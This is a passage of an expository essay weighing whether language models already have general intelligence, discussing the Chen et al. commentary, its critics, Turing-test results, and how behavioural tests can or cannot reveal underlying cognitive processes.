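Besides, the theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, not what a computer can output. A language model can output the claim that G is probably true, based on evidence that F is consistent, and such claims can be wrong. Mathematicians are in much the same position when they rely on axioms whose consistency they can't prove without assuming something stronger.

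## The claim that behaviour already shows general intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, that some machines already have general intelligence. They use the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do.

In passages quoted by Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues say that we should judge machines the way we judge other people. You can't observe a colleague's understanding of a contract directly, but if she explains it and spots the problem in clause 12, you conclude that she understands it because nothing else explains her behaviour as well. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Chen and colleagues think that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence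 on much weaker evidence than current models provide.

### Three levels of evidence

The commentary sorts the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The Turing-test level includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that leading models had reached the first two levels by February 2026, and that the third isn't necessary for general intelligence because few people reach it. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude's help nine months later might count towards the third level, but a joint discovery is weaker evidence of what the model could do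 alone.

Chen and colleagues also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, superhuman ability or a humanlike way of thinking. Block would have accepted the last point but still denied that processing like the lookup machine's is intelligent.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the commentary for switching from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because people often use the second term for a more demanding standard, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues set, which GPT-5 fell well short of.

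### Agency, embodiment and error

One objection is that language models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues accept that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked, and say that such a system would still be intelligent. In a comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in response to new situations. The oracle comparison doesn't answer this. An assistant can be intelligent without ever proposing a project, but will fail at many human tasks if they can't work out what to do next when a project goes wrong.

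Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence needs a body. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. But Hawking grew up with a working body, so his case, like that of the amnesic patient K.C., is evidence that a mind can stay intelligent after losing an ability, not that it could have become intelligent without it. Conner thinks the real worry is about learning from feedback, and a body is only one way to get feedback. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that a system can use feedback without a body.

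Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement. A disembodied alien might therefore be intelligent without meeting Chen and colleagues' starting definition. They could reply that its "almost all" allows some exceptions, but then they would need to say how many.

Models also state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues reply that this is becoming less common and that people have false memories and biases too. This is a good reply to the claim that a generally intelligent system would never make such errors. It is a weaker reply to a commenter who says that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge is weak, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. That objection is about whether a system can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

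### The Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed

The best-known evidence for the lowest level comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in March 2025. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the commentary.) In each game, a judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and both tried to seem human. After five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person, so a machine that judges could not tell from a person would win about half its games.

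The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game. The simpler instructions told a model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it practical information such as recent news. The "persona" instructions also told it to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models.

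| Machine | Wins against undergraduates | Wins against Prolific judges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games and 205 new Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) reports that GPT-5 won 59% of its games with a persona, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa had won 65% against Prolific judges in the five-minute games, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, though the difference could also be due to chance.

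These results show that models can imitate people well in short conversations, but they are much weaker evidence of intelligence. GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona as without it, although its weights were the same. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, yet nobody thinks ELIZA is as intelligent as GPT-4o. Benjamin Bergen himself says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

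The judges' questions help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most successful judges typed something strange or tried a known trick for getting around a model's instructions. Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no single Turing test, and borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. By that distinction, GPT-4.5 passed a mostly friendly version.

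Chen and colleagues can accept all this, because their case doesn't depend on the Turing test alone. A model's success on difficult new problems is much better evidence of general intelligence than its ability to pass as a shy young person in conversation.

### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied briefly in *Nature* and at greater length in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse an increasingly good approximation of intelligent behaviour with intelligence itself.

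Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly argue that different processes can produce similar behaviour. They discuss a 1964 study in which pigeons learned to tell photographs containing people from photographs without them, and could do the same with new ones. They say this doesn't show that pigeons can reason abstractly or flexibly beyond what they were trained to do.

They also argue that high benchmark scores can mislead, because developers train models on the tests themselves or on artificial data that closely resemble them. They cite research in which medical models became unreliable after small changes to the questions, but still answered accurately when key information was missing, so the models probably weren't using that information.

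Finally, they say that current systems lack the robustness that general intelligence requires, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support. Because that definition is based only on behaviour, they can use it to argue that models don't perform well enough, but not that general intelligence requires more than good performance.

### How models judge the news

Their most direct evidence that models and people judge differently comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi also worked on. It compared six language models' judgments of news outlets with those of experts and ordinary people. One of the researchers explains in Scientific American that the models and 50 people rated the credibility of sources and justified their ratings. The models often agreed with the experts, but Loru and colleagues concluded that the models may have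 relied on associations between words instead of reasoning about the context.

According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment when the evidence was mixed, while the models tended to give confident answers even when the input described the evidence as uncertain.

An earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), gives figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers gave each model text from the homepages of 2,302 news sites and compared its verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company that employs people to rate news sites. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the sites it considered unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rated 33% of them unreliable. All three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with centrist or left-leaning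 ones.

The models also listed the homepage words that had supposedly determined their verdicts. For unreliable sites, these included "deep state" and "fake news". This fits the idea that the models were reacting to vocabulary, but it is weak evidence about their processing, because a model's list of reasons may be as inaccurate as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers. A better test would add "deep state" to a reliable site's homepage and see whether the verdict changed. NewsGuard's raters also consider things like a site's policy on corrections, which its homepage may not show.

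The difference in confidence is more convincing, but it is still a difference in behaviour. The models and the people gave similar final ratings but responded differently to uncertainty, and an observer could see this without looking inside either. This supports the claim that final ratings alone can mislead, but not the stronger claim that no amount of behavioural evidence would be enough.

### Examples that newer systems have overtaken

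Some examples that Quattrociocchi and colleagues gave in early 2026 now look out of date. They said that the open mathematical problems models had solved were sometimes obscure rather than deep, but the Riemann Hypothesis is one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so obscurity can't explain why it went unsolved for so long. They also said that such results came mainly from searching and recombining existing techniques, which could still be true of the newer proof of the hypothesis.

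They said that models struggled with long tasks and unfamiliar situations. Since Anthropic's operating-system project and Astra's results on new games, it is no longer fair to say that models simply can't handle them. But both depended partly on a harness, and neither shows that the systems are reliable in general.

Their economic evidence has also aged. They argued that models could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, but the 2023 analyses they cited came before reasoning models. They also cited a 2025 estimate that AI would raise overall productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, which nobody can check yet. Chen and colleagues reply that profitability isn't a measure of intelligence, and they are right that a company can fail to profit from a very intelligent employee.

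The claim that models depend on people to set, check and correct their work has held up better. OpenAI's figures for October and Hong's trials with Epoch AI's tasks show that models still fall short on everyday research work.

### Maudlin's objection about background knowledge

The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour but denies that the inference works equally well for machines. In his comments on Daily Nous, he argues that an inference to the best explanation must consider everything we know. When a person gives a sensible answer, we also know that a human brain produced it. We don't know in detail how brains work, but we have good reason to think the person is doing something similar to what we do. We know that a language model came about very differently.

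Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you learned that many people had been making realistic fake fruit and that the shop might stock it, a quick look would no longer be enough, and it wouldn't be prejudice to treat the apples with more suspicion.

A good essay is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model trained on millions of essays than in a human, because imitation is a more plausible explanation for the model's essay. Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligent author of either kind would write a good essay 90% of the time, an unintelligent human 1% of the time, and an unintelligent model 50% of the time. If you initially think each author is as likely to be intelligent as not, a good essay should make you about 99% confident that the human is intelligent, but only about 64% confident that the model is.

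Maudlin's principle is correct, but it doesn't always favour scepticism. Imitation is a good explanation for a fluent essay about friendship, but a poor one for the solution to a previously unsolved problem. What we know also includes what researchers have found inside models. If a model works out that Dallas is in Texas before it names Austin, it is more plausible that it reasons in other cases. We learn only a little about how a trained model works from knowing how engineers trained it. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers behind the commentary, told Johnson that people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

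Another commenter asked Maudlin whether good enough results could ever convince him on their own. He said no, because a lookup table could produce the same output without intelligence. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute. The lookup table shows that good behaviour is possible without intelligence, but intelligence may still be a good explanation when the system is far too small to contain the table.

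### Calling a model "just" a predictor

Some dismissals of AI are much less careful than Maudlin's. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticise people who say that a model is "just" a next-token predictor, or "just" a machine, without saying which capacity it lacks. They call this habit "Justaism", a term they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

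Hussain and colleagues dispute the claim that predicting tokens is too simple a goal to produce thought. They point out that evolution shaped people through reproductive success, so a simple goal can produce a complicated system. Predicting what people write may also require a model to represent what the writers are trying to achieve. In addition, developers now train most models further with reinforcement learning, so models have often learned to do more than predict the next token.

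Hussain and colleagues accept that someone could define thinking as something only humans do, but consider this unhelpful. Biologists learned a great deal once they were willing to ask whether other animals have emotions or self-awareness. Hussain and colleagues also reject the claim that a model only memorises, unless the critic shows how much the model relies on memory and why this is incompatible with thought. Their reason is that people use memory for many reasoning tasks too.

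A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* says that the people whose work the software aggregates are intelligent and the software isn't, but doesn't explain what aggregation leaves out. The phrase "statistical approximation" doesn't explain what is missing either, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues go on to name judgment, error correction and reliable generalisation, which researchers can look for. Maudlin says that an intelligent system must do something "appropriately similar" to what we do. He doesn't specify which similarities matter, so his objection justifies caution, but researchers can't use it to decide what to look for inside a model.

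Hussain and colleagues don't argue that language models think. They exempt Searle's argument and research on particular failures from their criticism, because both give reasons. The comparison with evolution shows that a simple goal can lead to intelligence, but not that next-token prediction has done so.

### What the two sides agree on

Chen and colleagues and their critics share several premises. Both sides take people as the clearest example of general intelligence and treat behaviour as evidence of it. Chen and colleagues say that no single test is decisive, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues would expect a general intelligence to do well on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues do not think that intelligence requires a biological brain, and neither does Maudlin, who says that the inference from behaviour would be much more plausible for an alien made of silicon.

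Chen and colleagues also deny that a pocket calculator has general intelligence, despite its superhuman arithmetic. They can exclude it because its abilities are narrow, without considering how it processes information. A lookup table that answered any question wouldn't be narrow, so to exclude it they would have to add a condition on how a system produces its answers. They could accept such a condition and still argue that current models meet it.

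The remaining disagreement is partly about standards. Chen and colleagues compare a model with an individual person, who is ignorant of most subjects and often wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want dependable performance in unfamiliar conditions, which people also achieve only partly. The two sides could therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. Maudlin's disagreement with Chen and colleagues is instead about how likely a system built and trained in this way would be to produce the same behaviour without intelligence.

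## What missing processing would imply for behavioural tests

Behaviour can mislead even careful observers about the process that produces it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise playing cards, tapping his hoof to answer. Hans could answer even when his trainer was away, and a 1904 study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners' expressions changed slightly when Hans had tapped enough times, and he had learned to stop when he saw the change.

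### From a missing process to an inadequate test

The case against the original tests of Hans is that he passed them without any way of calculating, which arithmetic requires. An argument about general intelligence can take the same form. If a system passes a set of tests but lacks a process that general intelligence requires, then passing those tests isn't sufficient for general intelligence.

Suppose a language model with fixed weights passes an hour-long conversation test, and a critic says it lacks general intelligence because it can't keep new memories. A defender might reply that general intelligence doesn't require lasting memory, and point to people with severe amnesia who can still reason. Or the defender might say that the system does have lasting memory, in the notes that its harness saves and retrieves. Someone else might agree with the critic about the model but say the test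 was too short to reveal the problem. A model without notes would fail if the judge came back the next day and asked what they had talked about.

Pfungst used a better behavioural test to show that the horse Clever Hans could not do arithmetic. He did not need to examine the horse's brain. Researchers have found gaps in AI models in the same way. For example, a model that gave nearly perfect taxi directions in Manhattan often failed when researchers forced it to take detours.

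Block drew the much stronger conclusion that no behavioural test could be sufficient, however long or clever. This follows only if a system could lack the necessary process and still respond to every possible input as an intelligent being would. His lookup machine does this for a test of any fixed length, but a physically possible version could handle only a very short conversation.

Whether his conclusion follows also depends on why general intelligence requires the process. If general intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, a system without a necessary process must fail at some of those tasks. Some behavioural test would therefore show that the process is missing, though the test might take months to run. Every test could miss its absence only if the process matters regardless of what it enables a system to do. Many people have the intuition that it does in the case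 of the lookup machine. That intuition is harder to defend for lasting memory, which seems to matter mainly because of what people can do with it.

### Definition and evidence

The lookup machine is a good objection to a test used as a definition, because a single conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence this way in 1923, writing that "intelligence is what the tests test". *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) argues that AI researchers now make the same assumption when they treat reasoning as whatever reasoning benchmarks measure.

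A behavioural test can be good evidence of a process even if some systems pass without it. Similarly, a temperature of 39°C is good evidence of an infection, although a hot drink might produce the same reading. Doctors don't define infection by the reading, so they can ask how often it occurs without an infection. Anyone who uses a test as evidence of a process needs to know how often systems without that process pass.

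Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system has the process, and that systems with it pass the test 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would have the process and 180 of those would pass. If 30% of the other 800 also passed, that would add 240, so 180 of the 420 that passed would have the process, and a pass would raise the probability from 20% to about 43%. If only 1% of the other 800 passed, that would add 8, and a pass would raise the probability to 180/188, or about 96%.

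Passing more tests helps most when the tests are vulnerable to different shortcuts. In the first case, passing a second test of the same quality would raise the probability from 43% to about 69% if the results were independent. If the same shortcut worked on both tests, the second pass would add almost nothing. High scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks might therefore be much weaker evidence than they seem.

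Nobody knows these percentages for current language models. Researchers can get a rough idea by giving a test to systems that clearly lack the process, as Jones and Bergen did when they included ELIZA in their Turing test. ELIZA won 23% of its games without understanding the conversation. A more sophisticated system without understanding could presumably win more often, so this figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

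### When a failure misleads

In the same example, failing the test would lower the probability that the system has the process from 20% to about 3%, assuming that only one in ten systems with the process would fail. If an awkward format made half of them fail, a failure would lower the probability only to about 15%.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers often overlook the gap between competence (an underlying ability) and performance when they compare people with machines. For example, babies may drop their favourite toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists therefore measure how long babies look at something, which needs no hand control. Babies look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests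 that they expect the unsupported object to fall.

Changing a test's format doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because of the shape of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim with people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered its grammar. This made it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

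Firestone gives a similar example from image recognition. Some neural networks confidently labelled patterns that look meaningless to people as familiar objects, such as crossword puzzles. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer that a pattern only looked a bit like a crossword. When researchers made people choose from a few of the same labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. At least part of the difference between people and the networks therefore came from the restricted choice of labels.

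To make comparisons fairer, Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. Some failures remain even then. Nine image networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The format can't easily explain this, because people and networks chose between the same two answers. These networks are much older than current models, so the result illustrates the method rather than what AI can do now.

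Language models can also fail a test because of its format. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a shelf. A false-belief test asks where Anna will look, to check whether the test-taker understands that she can believe something untrue. A base model, which has had only pre-training, might respond with another quiz question instead of answering. But it might still give "drawer" a higher probability than "shelf" after the words "Anna will look for her keys in the". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model can show the relevant competence in this way, and that people often receive instructions and practice trials when models don't.

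A defender who blames a system's failure on the format of the test needs evidence. If the format is the cause, the system should succeed when a researcher changes the format and leaves the underlying problem the same.

### Tests that separate processes

A test is most useful for identifying a process when rival processes would produce different answers. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a "wug", then one of two of these creatures. Children correctly called them "wugs". They couldn't have memorised this plural, so they must have worked it out, presumably from a rule. Errors such as "goed" also point to a rule, since children rarely hear adults make them.

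Changing a problem's premises can similarly show whether a system is reasoning generally or relying on familiar patterns. If "abc" changes to "abd", the last letter has moved one step along the alphabet. If the alphabet instead begins a, b, d, c, e, then "abd" should change to "abc", because c follows d. A system that relies on the usual alphabet would answer "abe". Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested people and several GPT models with rearranged alphabets and with alphabets made of symbols. People did about as well as they did on the original problems, but the models did substantially worse.

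These were early models, and their failures have more than one possible explanation. A model might work out the analogy but lose track of the letter order in the unfamiliar alphabet. Researchers could check this by asking it which letter comes after a given one.

Tests can also add irrelevant details to see whether they change a system's answers. Konigsberg cites research in which adding a sentence with an irrelevant number to school arithmetic problems lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models, by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. Konigsberg considers this inconsistent with genuine reasoning. That seems too strong, because a person who understands arithmetic may also assume that every number in a problem is there for a reason. The result would be more informative alongside people's scores on the same altered test.

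Researchers can use longer problems to test whether a system repeats a general procedure. If it does, gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the answer, it should solve about 90% of ten-step problems and 61% of fifty-step ones. A system that depends on patterns from short problems would be more likely to fail abruptly beyond the lengths it trained on. Researchers have to rule out simpler causes of an abrupt failure, such as a limit on output length.

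The kind of mistake matters as well as the number, because two systems could both score 80% while making different mistakes. Answers that are off by exactly ten, for example, would fit the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, whereas a system that loses a digit while copying would make different errors.

Psychologists also use response times. In a 1971 experiment that Konigsberg describes, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. People took about one second longer for every extra 60 degrees between the orientations, as one would expect if they were rotating the object in their minds. The right measurement of behaviour can therefore reveal a good deal about an internal process.

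### Explaining a concept and using it

People misunderstand concepts in fairly few ways, so teachers can test understanding with only a few questions. For instance, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that such tests work for language models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

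The researchers treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of examples that no person would mark entirely correctly without the right interpretation. But a model might have a wrong interpretation that no person has, mark the whole keystone correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

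Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested how well the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
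|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55, where guessing scores 1 | About 27% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then seemed to recognise that its words didn't rhyme. In another test, models answered questions and then graded their own answers in a separate query. A Claude model wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. This is correct, but the model disagreed with the answer when grading it.

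The researchers asked language models for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them which of the two they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. This makes it unlikely that severe self-contradiction is unavoidable in language models.

The study's main weakness is that it doesn't report how often people make the same errors. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but many students can recite a definition without being able to apply it, and a person who knows what a Shakespearean sonnet is may still write a bad one. The researchers accept that a definition alone may be too weak a test of understanding, but they found that also requiring some correct classifications improved the results only modestly.

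Some errors could also be failures of performance. For example, a model receives words as tokens and not as sounds, which may make rhyming unusually hard for it. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates don't describe current systems. The study is still good evidence that a model's correct explanation of a concept is a weaker sign than you might expect that the model can use it.

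### Proposals to look beyond scores

Konigsberg wants AI research to change as psychology did from the late 1950s, when psychologists stopped studying only observable behaviour and began to infer internal processes. The claims "the model scored 86%" and "the model understands language" would then need separate evidence. Researchers would look inside models, develop theories that predict how different processes fail, and track how abilities emerge during training.

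Different mechanisms can produce the same output. Konigsberg concludes that even a better benchmark couldn't show which mechanism a system uses, because benchmarks record only inputs and outputs.

This is true of a single answer, but less true of a pattern of answers. The answer to each carefully chosen question can rule out some of the mechanisms that fit the earlier answers. Konigsberg recommends changing the inputs to see what affects a model's answers, and regards this as going beyond the behavioural approach. But such a test still uses only inputs and outputs, and a judge in the Turing test has always been free to ask altered questions. The proposal is a good criticism of how researchers usually interpret scores, but it doesn't rule out behavioural tests as a source of evidence about processes.

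A behavioural test also depends on theories that make accurate predictions. Konigsberg suggests that a reasoner should do well on problems with a familiar structure and new content but struggle when the structure is new, while a memoriser should do the opposite. It isn't clear why a memoriser would cope with a new structure. A memoriser that matched problems by their content would probably repeat the answer to the old problem and get the new one wrong.

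Konigsberg considers the objection that we only need to know whether a system works. He accepts this for conditions in which the system has been tested, but argues that the process matters under new conditions because a system that reasons will generalise differently from one that matches patterns. He also considers the objection that methods for inspecting models are immature, and replies that they should supplement behavioural tests, not replace them. He acknowledges that researchers would still need a way to decide which processes should count as reasoning.

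Mitchell's recommendations are more practical and come from research on babies and animals. She advises researchers to be wary of their tendency to see human qualities in other creatures. A monkey's bared-teeth "smile", for example, is a sign of terror. She also advises them to design control experiments that could prove them wrong, vary the test questions, and investigate how a system gets its answers.

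Her group applied this approach to ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, by asking for the rule behind each answer. When they solved a puzzle correctly, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the AI models about 70%. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that accuracy can overestimate models' competence when the puzzles are in text and underestimate it when they are images.

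The rules a model states are useful evidence, but it may describe a different method from the one it used, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it had added two numbers. An unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one, since several rules can fit the same examples.

Control experiments can take a long time. Mitchell describes a 2007 study which suggested that babies prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones. Other researchers reported in 2012 that the babies might have been responding to a character that bounced, and the original study's first author challenged their work in 2015. In 2024, an experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Developers would have replaced an AI model many times in those 17 years. But researchers can repeat an experiment on a model thousands of times in a day, without recruiting participants.

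*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", a bias towards judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. The best protection is to give people the same test under comparable conditions. In the ConceptARC study, people scored 90% on stating the intended rule, which is a more realistic standard than 100%.

### What a pass still establishes

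Even if a system lacks a process that general intelligence requires, its test results still show what it did under the tested conditions. They can also support predictions about similar cases. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. This holds even if the model has misunderstood the subject in a way no person would.

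A missing process can undermine the prediction that a system will do equally well on a different kind of task. A program that detects disease in one hospital's X-rays might be very useful there, whether or not it understands vision. But its score there is much weaker evidence of how it would perform with another hospital's scanner. People who want to use it at the second hospital should test it on that scanner's images first.

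Some results are correct regardless of how the model produced them. If a model writes a mathematical proof and a reliable program verifies every step, the proof is correct whether the model reasoned its way to it or found it by luck.
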